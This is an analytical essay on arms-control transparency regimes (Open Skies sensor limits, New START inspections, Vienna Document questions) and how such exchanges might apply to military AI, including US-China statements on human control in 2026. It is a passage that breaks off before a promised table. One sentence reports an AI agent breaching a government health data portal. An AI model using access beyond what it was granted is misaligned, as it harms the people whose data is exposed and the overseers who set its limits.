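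The Russians therefore have about a day to hide things in hangars along the route. That is enough time to hide a prototype, but not a runway or 300 tanks. The aircraft must also fly directly from point to point, without circling or crossing its own path. The Norwegians can see what is outdoors at a base at eleven o'clock on Tuesday, but they cannot keep watching until the evening. This limit on viewing time keeps routines and movements hidden, just as the limits on the cameras keep small objects hidden.

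Distance limits worked similarly. A flight from the Russian airfields at Vorkuta and Magadan could cover up to 6,500 kilometres, and its cameras could photograph up to 50 kilometres on each side. Even the longest flight could therefore photograph no more than 650,000 square kilometres, about 4 per cent of Russia.

### A tank at thirty centimetres

The aircraft may carry four kinds of sensor: photographic cameras, video cameras, infra-red scanners that record heat, and radar that produces images through cloud and darkness. The treaty limits each sensor's *ground resolution*, which it defines as the smallest distance at which an observer can see two objects on the ground as separate. It also forbids equipment for collecting radio and other electronic signals.

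Open Skies allows photographs with a resolution no finer than 30 centimetres. This is roughly like dividing the ground into 30-centimetre squares and showing each in a single shade of grey. A tank's hull, about 7 metres long and 3.6 metres wide, would cover about 23 squares by 12, or some 280 in all. A family car, 4.5 metres by 1.8, would cover 15 by 6, or 90.

An image in which each square covers 30 centimetres is detailed enough to recognise a tank. The turret is about ten squares across, and the hull is much wider than a car. An analyst can tell tanks from trucks, count them and see how they are parked. But a crew hatch 60 centimetres wide is only two squares across. A 25-centimetre gunner's sight is smaller than one square and blends into the metal around it, and a row of smoke-grenade tubes ten centimetres apart becomes one patch.

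Resolution limits whether an observer can separate two objects, but a single thin object can still show through the blur if it stands out against its background. The gun barrel is narrower than a square, yet it or its shadow may appear as a faint line, particularly on snow.

The table gives the same tank under each sensor.

| Sensor | Sharpest resolution allowed | Size of the tank's hull in squares | What an observer can make out |
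|---|---|---|---|
| Photographic camera | 30 cm | 23 by 12 | The shape of the hull and turret |
| Video camera | 30 cm | 23 by 12 | Much the same, with a live display on board |
| Infra-red scanner | 50 cm | 14 by 7 | A rougher outline, and perhaps an engine that has been running |
| Radar | 3 m | About 2 by 1 | A bright spot of about the right size |

The radar limit corresponds to distinguishing two reflectors whose centres are five metres apart. Tanks closer together than that would tend to merge in the image, so radar may show that a vehicle park is full without giving an exact count. Infra-red was probably more contentious, because a warm engine can indicate readiness. For the first four years after the treaty took effect, members could use infra-red sensors only if both sides to a flight agreed.

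A resolution limit needs enforcement because the same camera takes sharper pictures from lower down. Each camera therefore has a minimum operating height. The Federation of American Scientists' *Quotas and Maximum Flight Distances*, which reproduces annexes to the treaty, describes how members certify each type of aircraft and its sensors before use. They examine the equipment on the ground and in flight, and any member may take part. During the mission, monitors from the host state sit beside the sensor operators. On the way in and out of the country, the sensors stay behind covers that the crew can remove only from outside the aircraft.

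The Open Skies Treaty sets a minimum level of detail as well as a maximum. A host may insist on supplying the observation aircraft itself, and without a minimum it could comply with every limit while giving observers images too poor to use. A host that supplies the aircraft must therefore install every category of sensor at the maximum permitted performance, and its radar must be able to distinguish objects six metres apart.

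The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that anyone can now buy satellite images with a resolution of 25 centimetres, which is sharper than Open Skies allows. Members can allow sharper images only by consensus in a joint commission, so a single objection blocks the change. Agreed terms for AI would go out of date even sooner, so it would help if the level of detail could be changed without everyone's consent.

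### Who gets the pictures

The treaty's rules for handling film suggest how little the members trusted one another. The crew may not transmit anything during the flight. After landing, both sides watch as the film goes into a sealed container, and officials from one side may follow each step while the other develops it. If the aircraft carried two cameras and produced two original negatives, the side that did not supply the aircraft chooses first, so nobody gains by making one negative worse.

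Any other member can then ask for copies of the images. Under New START, Russia and the United States could not share each other's coordinates with anyone else. Under Open Skies, a small state with no satellites or observation aircraft could order pictures of a Russian airfield that Norway had photographed. Russia would hold copies of the same film, so the two sides could discuss the airfield using an image that neither disputed. These shared images were probably the main thing members got from the treaty that they could not buy from a satellite company.

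Wide sharing also limits the level of detail. A state that lets a neighbour photograph its territory is in effect showing the images to every member, so the limit on their sharpness has to be acceptable even for the member it likes least. An exchange about AI between two states could therefore use more detailed fields than one among thirty.

### Agreed words and an agreed blur

The Vienna Document and Open Skies both limit how detailed the shared information is, but they differ in who chooses what is shared. In the Vienna Document's annual exchange, a state describes its own forces in agreed terms, while on an Open Skies flight the observers choose what to look at, using sensors with an agreed limit on resolution.

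A written declaration can include facts that a photograph of a barracks can't show, such as which division the brigade belongs to or how many tanks it will receive next year. But a state answers only the questions on the form, so its neighbours won't learn about a new kind of weapon that the form doesn't cover. A state can also lie easily, since typing "30 tanks" takes no more effort than typing "50 tanks".

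A camera records whatever is outdoors, including things the negotiators had no word for. To hide 20 tanks from it, a state has to find sheds for them, and to fake 20 it has to build dummies that look right from above. A photograph of 30 tanks is therefore better evidence than a declaration of 30. Its likelihood ratio is higher because a state with no tanks is much less likely to produce the photograph than the declaration. But a photograph records only surfaces on one day, and does not show orders or intentions.

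States could declare whether a software system can release a weapon without a person's approval, just as they declare whether a tank has night vision. Miotto's proposal to apply the Vienna Document to AI starts from this kind of exchange.

The blur has no obvious counterpart in software. Blurring a photograph works because the important parts of military equipment tend to be large. A tank is large and the secret sight on top of it is small, so hiding everything below 30 centimetres removes most of the secrets and keeps the tank. Software doesn't follow this pattern. Suppose a drone system has 2,000 lines of settings, and one line determines whether an operator must approve each strike. An inspector who saw every tenth line would have a nine in ten chance of missing that one, and might still see a radio frequency that an enemy could jam. Someone could write a summary that included the approval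 rule and left out the frequency, but that person would be choosing what to include, and the inspector would again be relying on the owner's description.

As a partial substitute, observers could watch a system in a trial and record only whether it stopped for approval before each simulated strike. They would see its behaviour but not its code, much as the camera shows a tank but not its fittings. As with a demonstration, though, an operator could change the settings as soon as the observers left. Observers could also look at the electricity and cooling of a military data centre, which are large, physical and fairly well suited to an aircraft's infra-red scanner. From these they might estimate how much computing goes on inside, but not whether anyone has to approve the results.

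Negotiators could still borrow the idea of a minimum level of detail from Open Skies, since it makes sense for written declarations too. A state could enter the Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" in almost any field on human control without revealing how much control people have. A form could rule out that answer by asking whether a person approves each target and accepting only "yes" or "no".

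## What the exchanges achieved and how they ended

Russia and the United States carried out 328 inspections under New START and sent each other more than 25,000 notifications. Open Skies members flew more than 1,500 missions over one another's territory. Yet New START has expired, Russia and the United States have both left Open Skies, and Russia no longer reports under the Vienna Document. Anyone who wants a similar exchange for military AI needs to know what governments gained from these three and why they stopped taking part.

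### What the data added to satellite images

Both sides used New START's inspections and notifications heavily from the beginning. Each made all 18 of its permitted inspections in 2011, and by some point in 2012 they had exchanged over 2,300 notifications, according to *New START Treaty Implementation Update*.

American officials had promised the Senate that the exchanges would be worthwhile. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START and Verification* (2011) quotes James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, who considered the treaty "from an intelligence perspective only" and concluded, "We're better off with it." The Senate Foreign Relations Committee expected analysts to learn each missile's maintenance routine over time. They all wanted the treaty ratified, so their praise is weak evidence.

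Better evidence comes from what American analysts could no longer determine once the data exchange stopped. The US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), which covers 2024, states with "high confidence" that Russia had not exceeded the treaty's limits on a large scale. But it also states that Russia was probably close to the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads for much of the year and may have exceeded it by a small number at times. Satellites and other intelligence were still good enough to rule out a large violation, but the exchange would have helped determine whether Russia had gone slightly over the limit.

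Notifications had indirectly helped American analysts estimate how many warheads Russia had deployed. When a Russian submarine went in for long maintenance and its missiles were removed, the warheads on them no longer counted as deployed, so the analysts could adjust their estimate. The US State Department concedes that even restoring all the data and inspections would have left some uncertainty about the exact number.

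A calculation by Ivan Oelrich of the Federation of American Scientists, reproduced by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, suggests that ten warhead inspections a year give inspectors a good chance of detecting cheating. If Russia put extra warheads on 10 per cent of its missiles and lied about them, an inspector checking one missile at random would have a 90 per cent chance of picking a correctly declared one. The chance of picking ten of these in a row would be 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 35 per cent, so the inspectors would have roughly a two-in-three chance of finding a false entry within a year. If Russia cheated on 20 per cent of its missiles, their chance would be about 90 per cent.

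The calculation assumes that the host cannot steer inspectors away from the overloaded missiles. It also assumes that Russia has already declared how many warheads each missile carries. An inspector who finds four warheads on a missile learns almost nothing about the rest of the force without that declaration, but if Russia declared three, the inspector knows that Russia lied.

### Disputes that the exchanges exposed

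Inspections under the older START treaty produced many disputes about compliance. An American report in 2005 listed a significant number as unresolved. By 2010 the State Department had concluded that Russia had stayed within START's central limits for all 15 years, and an official said that the two sides had settled most of the issues, which largely came from different interpretations of the inspection rules.

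A dispute under New START lasted longer. The United States had converted 56 submarine missile launchers and 41 B-52H bombers so that they could no longer carry nuclear weapons, and it stopped counting them. Russia complained for years that it could not confirm the conversions. If its doubts were justified, the United States had 97 more launchers and bombers than it declared. The United States replied that it had invited Russia to exhibitions of the converted equipment and that Russia could examine it as the treaty allowed (Bugos, 2023, *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*). The disagreement was still open when the treaty broke down, but it concerned particular launchers and bombers, which are easier to discuss than a general suspicion of cheating.

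### The withdrawals from Open Skies

The United States announced in May 2020 that it was leaving Open Skies, and its withdrawal took effect on 22 November. It complained that Russia was restricting flights. Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres. It also kept aircraft at least 10 kilometres from its border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia that Russia recognises as states. In September 2019 it refused to let an American and Canadian team fly over Tsentr, a large military exercise.

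Russia had an answer to each complaint. For example, it blamed the Kaliningrad rule on a Polish flight in 2014 that had disrupted civilian air traffic. But its refusal of a flight over the Tsentr exercise was hard to excuse, since observing large exercises is close to the purpose of the treaty.

The United States lost little information by leaving the Open Skies Treaty, because its satellites took better images than the treaty flights did, but its allies lost more. Russia then asked the remaining members to promise not to pass images to the United States. It did not get the assurances it wanted and left on 18 December 2021, about ten weeks before it invaded Ukraine.

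### The questions Russia did not answer

Ukraine used the Vienna Document's procedure for unusual military activity in April 2021, when Russia was gathering troops near the Ukrainian border and in Crimea. Russia's response did not satisfy Ukraine, and Russia did not attend the meeting that followed. Later that month, Russia's defence minister ordered troops back to their bases, but some of their equipment stayed.

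Ukraine tried again on 11 February 2022. It received no reply within the 48 hours allowed, so it called a meeting with Russia and the other participating states. Russia did not attend. At a further meeting on 18 February, the American ambassador to the OSCE, Michael Carpenter, said that Russia probably had between 169,000 and 190,000 personnel in and near Ukraine, compared with about 100,000 on 30 January. These figures came from American intelligence, though he announced them at a meeting held under the Vienna Document.

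The Russian government held that it could move troops around its own territory as it liked. It could argue that no single exercise had crossed a threshold, and the other participating states could not force it to disclose more.

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania questioned Belarus, where Russian troops had arrived for a joint exercise. Belarus replied, but the three governments found the reply inadequate. The Belarusian foreign minister also said publicly that no Russian soldier would remain after the exercise. On 20 February, the day the exercise was due to end, Belarus announced that the troops would stay, and four days later some of them crossed into Ukraine.

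Russia stopped reporting under the Vienna Document in 2023 and left the CFE Treaty the same year. The Vienna Document exchange had been incomplete since 2014.

### New START without inspectors

New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and at first neither side objected. The United States was ready to receive Russian inspectors again from June 2022. That August it gave notice of an inspection in Russia, and the Russian government refused. Russia said Western sanctions kept its own inspectors from getting visas and making travel arrangements, but the United States denied this. In November, Russian officials called off a meeting of the treaty's commission at the last minute, saying the order came from the highest "political level".

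Putin announced the suspension on 21 February 2023, although the treaty had no provision for one. Russia stopped sending notifications a week later. It promised to stay within the treaty's limits but would no longer provide the data used to verify this.

The United States responded in stages, which the US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) sets out:

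- On 30 March it withheld its six-monthly data, after confirming that Russia would not send its own.
- On 1 June it stopped sending the treaty's notifications.
- The same day it revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and the standing clearances for their aircraft.
- It also declined to provide telemetry.

Washington offered to reverse these steps if Russia complied. American and Russian officials had met in late May, and a State Department official said afterwards that Russia "refused to change their current course", according to Arms Control Today's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal*.

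On 15 May the United States published its own totals for the three limits. The Russian government, which used to receive the location and number of every American missile, now had roughly the same information as the public.

Some notifications continued after Russia suspended New START. The United States kept announcing missile launches under a 1988 agreement and major strategic exercises under a 1989 one, and Russia said it would keep announcing launches too. These agreements were separate from New START, so Russia could suspend the treaty without affecting them. This is a good reason to put the most important AI notifications in a separate agreement.

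In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after it expired, but Trump did not take up the offer. Thomas DiNanno, the American official in charge of arms control, told a disarmament conference that an extension would not have helped the United States even if the law had allowed it, because a treaty with only one other nuclear power was "simply inappropriate" by 2026 (Fox News, 2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

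Axios reported at the time that negotiators had discussed an informal promise to respect the limits for six months. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, replied that he could hardly imagine an informal extension. In the podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026), Jeffrey Lewis explains that such a promise would mean little because, without the treaty's definitions, each government could decide for itself what counted as a deployed weapon.

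### No replacement by December 2026

No formal talks on a replacement had begun by the start of December 2026, despite several announcements that sounded like a beginning.

The day after the treaty expired, Peskov said both sides saw the need to start talks "as soon as possible", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*. The United States wanted to include China, but China's ambassador said his country would not join disarmament negotiations at this stage because its arsenal was much smaller. By October, Russia saw no conditions for resuming even a two-way dialogue on strategic stability, according to Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026).

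Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and issued a four-point statement, which Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives in full. The last point says that the three countries "will conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks", but gives no date or format. The next day Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said there were no grounds to expect a formal dialogue, either with the United States alone or with China as well, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026). Bashinform's *Ушаков* (2026) reported that Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said a week after the summit that nobody had yet planned separate three-way consultations on nuclear risks.

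According to UA.News' *Russia and the United States are continuing negotiations*, Peskov has also described a working-level exchange with the Americans about "security architecture". He was answering a question about security after the war in Ukraine, so his remark is not good evidence of nuclear talks.

A smaller agreement may be more realistic. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that the United States, Russia and China agree to notify one another before missile launches. Russia already has such agreements with the other two. China has resisted new commitments of this kind, but it voluntarily gave the United States and other countries advance notice of missile tests into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026.

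### Did the exchanges depend on restraint?

One pessimistic view is that exchanges work only between states that already want restraint. The end of New START fits this view well. The dispute over converted bombers was years old, and Russia had kept inspecting despite it. The new factor was the war in Ukraine. Andrey Baklitskiy, an arms-control researcher whom Bugos quotes, wrote that the treaty "is suspended because relations are bad, it's a political decision." The analyst Heather Williams thought Russia had tried to use the treaty to pressure Washington to stop supporting Ukraine. If either is right, better forms or more precise definitions would not have saved the treaty.

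But relations had been bad long before 2022. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and Western governments imposed sanctions, yet inspections continued for another six years. The two sides together were allowed 36 inspections a year, or 324 over the nine years before the pandemic. They used practically all of that allowance, carrying out 328 inspections before the pause.

Russia also kept roughly to its limits after it stopped sharing data, if the American assessment for 2024 is right that it committed no large-scale breach. A state may therefore observe limits without sharing data, just as a hostile state may share data for years.

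I think the evidence supports only a narrower version of the pessimist's claim, which is that an exchange lasts while each government values what it receives, or the reassurance it gives, more than what it could gain by withholding. Launch notifications survived because a misread missile test could start a nuclear war, which would be a disaster for the sender too. Inspections gave Russia less protection from that danger, and Russia could put pressure on Washington by refusing them.

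### Was refusal a warning?

Even a failing exchange is arguably useful, because a state with something to hide has to refuse in public. In February 2022, Russia did not answer Ukraine's question about its troops, though it could easily have done so if they had really been on exercise.

The trouble is that Russia refused on other occasions as well.

| What Russia refused | What happened next |
|---|---|
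| An Open Skies flight over the Tsentr exercise, September 2019 | The exercise ended without an attack |
| A meeting about its troops near Ukraine, April 2021 | Russia sent some of the troops back to base |
| A meeting about its troops near Ukraine, February 2022 | Russia invaded nine days later |
| A New START inspection, August 2022 | The United States later found no large-scale breach of the limits |

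Four well-known cases cannot give a reliable rate, but they show why a refusal from Russia was hard to interpret. A government that is bluffing has as much reason to stay silent as one that plans to attack, since an honest answer would end the bluff. A government may also refuse in retaliation, without planning an attack, as the United States did when it withheld its New START data in 2023.

Suppose Ukraine's neighbours put the chance of a Russian invasion at 30 per cent before Ukraine asks its question. They think Russia would refuse to answer 95 per cent of the time if it planned to invade and 70 per cent of the time if it did not. (All figures here are invented.) The likelihood ratio is 95 divided by 70, or about 1.4, so a refusal raises their estimate only to 37 per cent. If Russia instead had a long habit of answering, and would refuse only 10 per cent of the time without a plan to invade,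 the ratio would be 9.5 and the same refusal would raise the estimate to 80 per cent.

A refusal is therefore most informative when it comes from a state that usually answers. By 2022 Russia had spent years restricting flights and avoiding questions, so another refusal added little to what satellite images already suggested. The refusal still had some diplomatic value, because governments that doubted American intelligence could see for themselves that Russia had declined to offer an innocent explanation.

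Belarus is harder to reconcile with optimism about the exchanges. It answered the question and promised that the Russians would leave, and anyone reassured by that was worse off than if Belarus had said nothing.

No state has a record of answering questions about its military AI under an agreed procedure. If a state refused next year to say whether its drones needed approval to fire, its rivals would have no earlier behaviour to compare the refusal with, and it could equally reflect ordinary secrecy or a plan to attack. Routine questions about systems that worry nobody, asked when tensions are low, would give rivals a record of how the state normally responds.

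## What states already say about their military AI, and what they have been urged to say

No government is publicly known to have given a rival a declaration of how it uses military AI. Governments have instead made public statements, most a sentence or two long and nearly all about keeping humans in control. Researchers have urged governments to disclose more, and some have worked out what an information exchange might contain.

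### Promises about nuclear weapons

In 2022 France, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly promised the other members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep humans in control of, and involved in, every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons.

The word "informing" extends this to software that warns a president of incoming missiles, because the warning informs the decision whether to fire back. A person therefore has to be involved at that stage as well as when the order goes out. But the three governments didn't define involvement. An officer who spends twenty minutes comparing the warning with other sensors is involved, but arguably so is one who has ten seconds to pass it on.

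In 2024, the United States and China agreed on a narrower point, "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in War on the Rocks. This covers the decision but not the warning that leads to it. If an AI system mistook a research rocket for an attack, and a president who believed the warning ordered a strike, the strike would be consistent with the statement because a human made the decision.

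In her War on the Rocks article, Lonergan worries about those earlier stages. She argues that AI used for early warning or to suggest courses of action could push leaders towards escalation even if nobody lets a machine launch anything. The narrow wording probably made agreement easier, because neither government had to describe its warning systems.

### One summit, two readouts

In September 2026 Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to hold a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Each government published its own account, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The texts are nearly identical, except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence" and the Chinese one uses AI. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the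 White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the American term. The published accounts still differed on what to call the technology, whereas New START had 90 agreed definitions.

The Chinese account of the meeting adds that AI "must be kept under human control". Xi had said much the same in public the day before the summit ended. The principle applies to all AI, civilian as well as military.

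US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who prepared the ground for the agreement, said its purpose was "moving from opaque to more transparency". According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command". If that exchange ever covered the armed forces, it would come close to a declaration about arrangements for human control. But Bessent was speaking about advanced models generally, and practices are easier to share than facts about particular systems.

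The incident channel is the more concrete of the two agreements, but many of its details are still unannounced. The Greek outlet InfoCom noted in September that the White House had not said when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would send. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that nobody had announced who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

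Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested how the channel might work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Australia said this had already happened there, when an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. Kyle Chan of Brookings, a research institute in Washington, expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo added that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

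Most of these examples are civilian. The armed forces can find out without a new law that one of their own drones has gone astray, but they have stronger reasons than a company to keep quiet about it. Triolo thought that how long the channel lasted would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the same summit also produced an agreement to speed up work on military crisis communications. If an AI-guided Chinese drone flew towards an American warship, Beijing could plausibly use either the military line or the AI channel, and the technical staff who answered the AI channel might have no way to reach the ship's captain in time. The two governments would do well to agree in advance which line to use.

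Even a well-run channel would carry notifications rather than declarations. Each notification would concern a single event and arrive after something had gone wrong. An American officer who receives the message "our drone has malfunctioned" from China will want to know whether that type of drone normally waits for approval before it fires, and he can look this up only if China has already declared it.

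### What Bessent said in November

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding about military AI, and he described it in three ways, which The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports:

- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
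- The technology should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

These three versions promise different things. Suppose a commander approves an attack, and a swarm of drones then chooses and strikes 40 targets without further human approval. The first version seems to forbid this, since the swarm made 40 military decisions by itself. Read literally, it would also require a human in every routine decision, such as which truck carries the spare tyres. Under the second version, it depends on whether the 40 strikes count as "major". The third version permits the attack because a human was involved in launching it.

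China has published nothing so specific. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relies on the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. It does not mention military decisions. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but did not say what they would be or when anyone would negotiate them. Before the September summit, he had said that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is".

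The military part of the understanding therefore rests on Bessent's account. Xi may have agreed to a general principle that Bessent interpreted in military terms, or the two leaders may have discussed weapons and Beijing preferred not to publish it. The public evidence doesn't show which happened, and in either case a Chinese official could deny that his government had promised anything about drones.

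| Statement | Decisions covered | What a person must do | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, UK and US, 2022 | Using nuclear weapons, including the information behind the decision | Control critical actions and be involved in them | A joint written commitment |
| US and China, 2024 | Using nuclear weapons | Control the decision | An agreed statement |
| China's account of the September 2026 summit | AI in general | Keep AI "under human control" | A written readout |
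| US and China, November 2026 | "Any" military decisions, or only "major" ones | Be "involved" | Bessent's television interview |

All four statements concern human control. None names a system or gives an autonomy level or a tool category, so a foreign planner could not use them to work out how a particular drone is set up, which makes them very safe to give.

### The conference on autonomous weapons

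In separate talks in Geneva, states are trying to produce rules for *lethal autonomous weapons*, roughly, weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiaries. Its members held a five-day review conference in November 2026.

States gave a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews. They did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. The UN Secretary-General had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026, and in a General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had supported negotiations. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement"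 and said a binding instrument was still possible.

This process is about what states may do, and it doesn't require them to describe what they have. It could still help with declarations, because the experts will have to agree on when a weapon counts as autonomous. States could reuse that definition in a data exchange, much as the Vienna Document depends on a shared definition of a tank. But the experts may take the full two years and may choose vague words to get everyone's consent. Their subject also leaves out software that advises people without controlling a weapon.

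### What a supplier has published

OpenAI has publicly described a military AI deployment more fully than any of these government statements do. In February 2026 it released parts of its agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. By its account, the models would run only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as drones. OpenAI would keep running its own safety software and keep staff with security clearances involved. It also ruled out using the models to direct autonomous weapons.

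Publishing where a model runs could help a foreign analyst. A model that runs only in a data centre can't steer a drone that has lost its radio link, so if a drone keeps attacking after someone jams it, another program is probably steering it. The Pentagon evidently tolerated the publication, which suggests that a government can sometimes accept the risk of disclosing where a model runs.

The contract language on weapons is weaker than OpenAI's summary of it. The contract bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. That policy requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the Pentagon could change what the clause forbids by rewriting its own rules.

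OpenAI was answering domestic critics and had no reason to address Chinese planners. Terms like these also cover only the models that a company supplies under contract. The groups in the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest used an OpenAI model that anyone can download, and no agreement about classified networks restricts it.

### Proposals for saying more

Michael Horowitz, Lauren Kahn and Casey Mahoney argued in 2020 that governments could adapt Cold War confidence-building measures to military AI. A year later, Horowitz and Paul Scharre set out a range of options in *AI and International Stability*, including an agreement on incidents involving autonomous vehicles and keeping autonomous systems out of certain areas. The incidents agreement would be modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which gave American and Soviet ships rules for encountering each other.

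Both ideas avoid the problem of describing software. A captain can see whether an unmanned boat keeps its distance without knowing how its software works. But good behaviour on an ordinary day reveals little about what the boat would do in a war.

In work for UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, Ioana Puscas separates the risks of military AI into faults in the technology itself and dangers between states, such as miscalculation and escalation. The distinction helps in deciding what an information exchange is for, because a state can test its own software for faults but can't correct its misreading of a rival's software unless the rival tells it something.

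The workshop that Shoker led in 2023 drew on the practices of AI companies. It considered *system cards*, which describe what a model can do and where it fails, and agreements to share information about incidents. A system card has the same limitation as a test of the model alone. Incident reports are more promising because they describe what a system did while people were using it.

Most of these authors work in the West, but Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, from September 2026, presents both an American and a Chinese perspective on acceptable uses of AI in national security. An eventual declaration would have to make sense to officials in both countries, so it helps that authors from both are already discussing the terms.

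Lonergan argues that the US-China channel would not restrain AI development and has no means of enforcement or verification, so people should judge it as a confidence-building measure. Her contribution is mostly historical, and her most useful example is what grew out of the 1963 hotline. In 1987 Washington and Moscow agreed to set up the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which later carried New START's notifications. In 2013 they extended the centres' role to crises involving information technology. On 31 October 2016 Obama used the hotline to warn Putin about interference in the American election.

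Governments have extended a nuclear communication channel to cover software without creating a new institution, and a president has used the hotline to complain about something satellites could not photograph. Whether the warning worked is a separate question, and one message is weak evidence.

Lonergan also warns that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself. The US-China talks look vulnerable to this. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) traces them to a summit in May. Six months and two more summits later, the two sides had a dialogue that went by two different names, and a channel for which no threshold had been made public.

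### Miotto's case for looking at hardware

*The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Miotto, 2025) contains the most developed plan for an exchange. Miotto, who works at the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre, wants OSCE states to voluntarily apply the Vienna Document's procedures to military AI, and he thinks states outside the OSCE could do the same. He doesn't expect states to add AI to the document itself soon, given Russia's war against Ukraine.

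Miotto first sorts existing proposals by the problem they address. Some, such as system cards, deal with technical flaws in AI software. Others deal with suspicion between states, for example through hotlines or joint declarations on human control. He expects rivals to reject the technical measures, for three reasons.

The obvious obstacle to disclosure is security. A state that published the weaknesses of its target-recognition software would be telling an enemy how to fool it. The record on cyber weapons also suggests that governments that distrust one another are unlikely to let each other observe their exercises. Researchers are unsure whether anyone can test military AI well enough to confirm that it behaves as intended, so a recipient might be unable to verify even an honest system card.

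This argument is persuasive for software built for combat. It matters less for the commercial models that armed forces now buy, because OpenAI and other companies already publish system cards for many of them, which a Chinese analyst can download.

Since states won't open their software, Miotto focuses on the equipment it runs on. He imagines a state sending a drone with AI navigation to gather intelligence along its border. He suggests that the neighbours will care less about whether the software works well than about why the drone is there and whether it signals a change in military posture. Measures covering deployment and intentions could address these concerns without revealing any code.

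He recommends several, all adapted from the Vienna Document:

- **Plans and budgets.** States would share estimates of spending on military AI, their research and procurement plans, and any new doctrine that involves AI. Others could ask for clarification and discuss the answers at existing OSCE meetings.
- **Incidents.** A state whose AI system was involved in a dangerous incident would explain it quickly through a designated contact. States would also keep shared records giving the place, the type of weapon and what went wrong, such as a border crossing or a misidentified target.
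- **Demonstrations.** A state that deployed a new type of AI-equipped weapon would show it to the others. An armoured vehicle might plan its own path across a field and adjust it on the way, while the owner kept the algorithm and training data secret.

Miotto leaves out the observation of exercises, which he thinks states would find too intrusive. He also says little about the annual exchange of data on forces because, in his view, it has already had more attention than the chapters he uses.

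Miotto's best evidence that rivals would take part is the OSCE's work on cyber security. Between 2013 and 2016 its members adopted 16 voluntary measures, including exchanges of information on doctrine and strategy. The OSCE decides by consensus, so Russia accepted them too, some after it had seized Crimea. Miotto calls this a success, but he describes only the measures' adoption. He gives no figures on how many states sent information or on how good it was.

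The argument for demonstrations relies on Miotto's view that states may want adversaries to see how advanced their vehicles are. That motive makes demonstrations more likely, but it also means that hosts will choose to show what impresses. Visitors would see that a vehicle can drive itself but might learn nothing about who can stop it.

The larger weakness is that Miotto considers only the inside of the software, which states will hide, and the hardware, which they might show. He leaves out the deployment configuration, which is neither. In his own example of an accident, an AI-powered drone's navigation fails and the drone drifts into a rival's airspace. The rival will want to know at once whether somebody sent it and whether it can fire by itself. The rival can't learn that from a budget total or from last year's demonstration of how well the drone flies. An earlier entry stating that this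 type of drone navigates alone but cannot fire without an operator would at least give the rival something to compare with the owner's explanation, and the owner could write it without disclosing any code.

### Software with nothing to demonstrate

Miotto limits his plan to AI that improves weapons on the Vienna Document's list, such as tanks and combat aircraft. He excludes warships and nuclear command systems. Much military AI has no equipment of its own, however, which raises the question of how his measures would apply to it.

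An army could become able to strike far more targets in a day without buying new weapons. It could install a program on ordinary servers that processes drone video and intercepted messages and gives artillery commanders a new list of ranked targets every hour. Its officers might stop checking most of those targets. Satellite photographs would show no change, because the army would still have the same guns and trucks.

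Miotto's plan could be read generously to cover this program, because the program makes listed artillery more effective. An AI assistant that helps a general's staff plan a campaign would be much harder to include. The table compares the targeting program with Miotto's self-driving vehicle.
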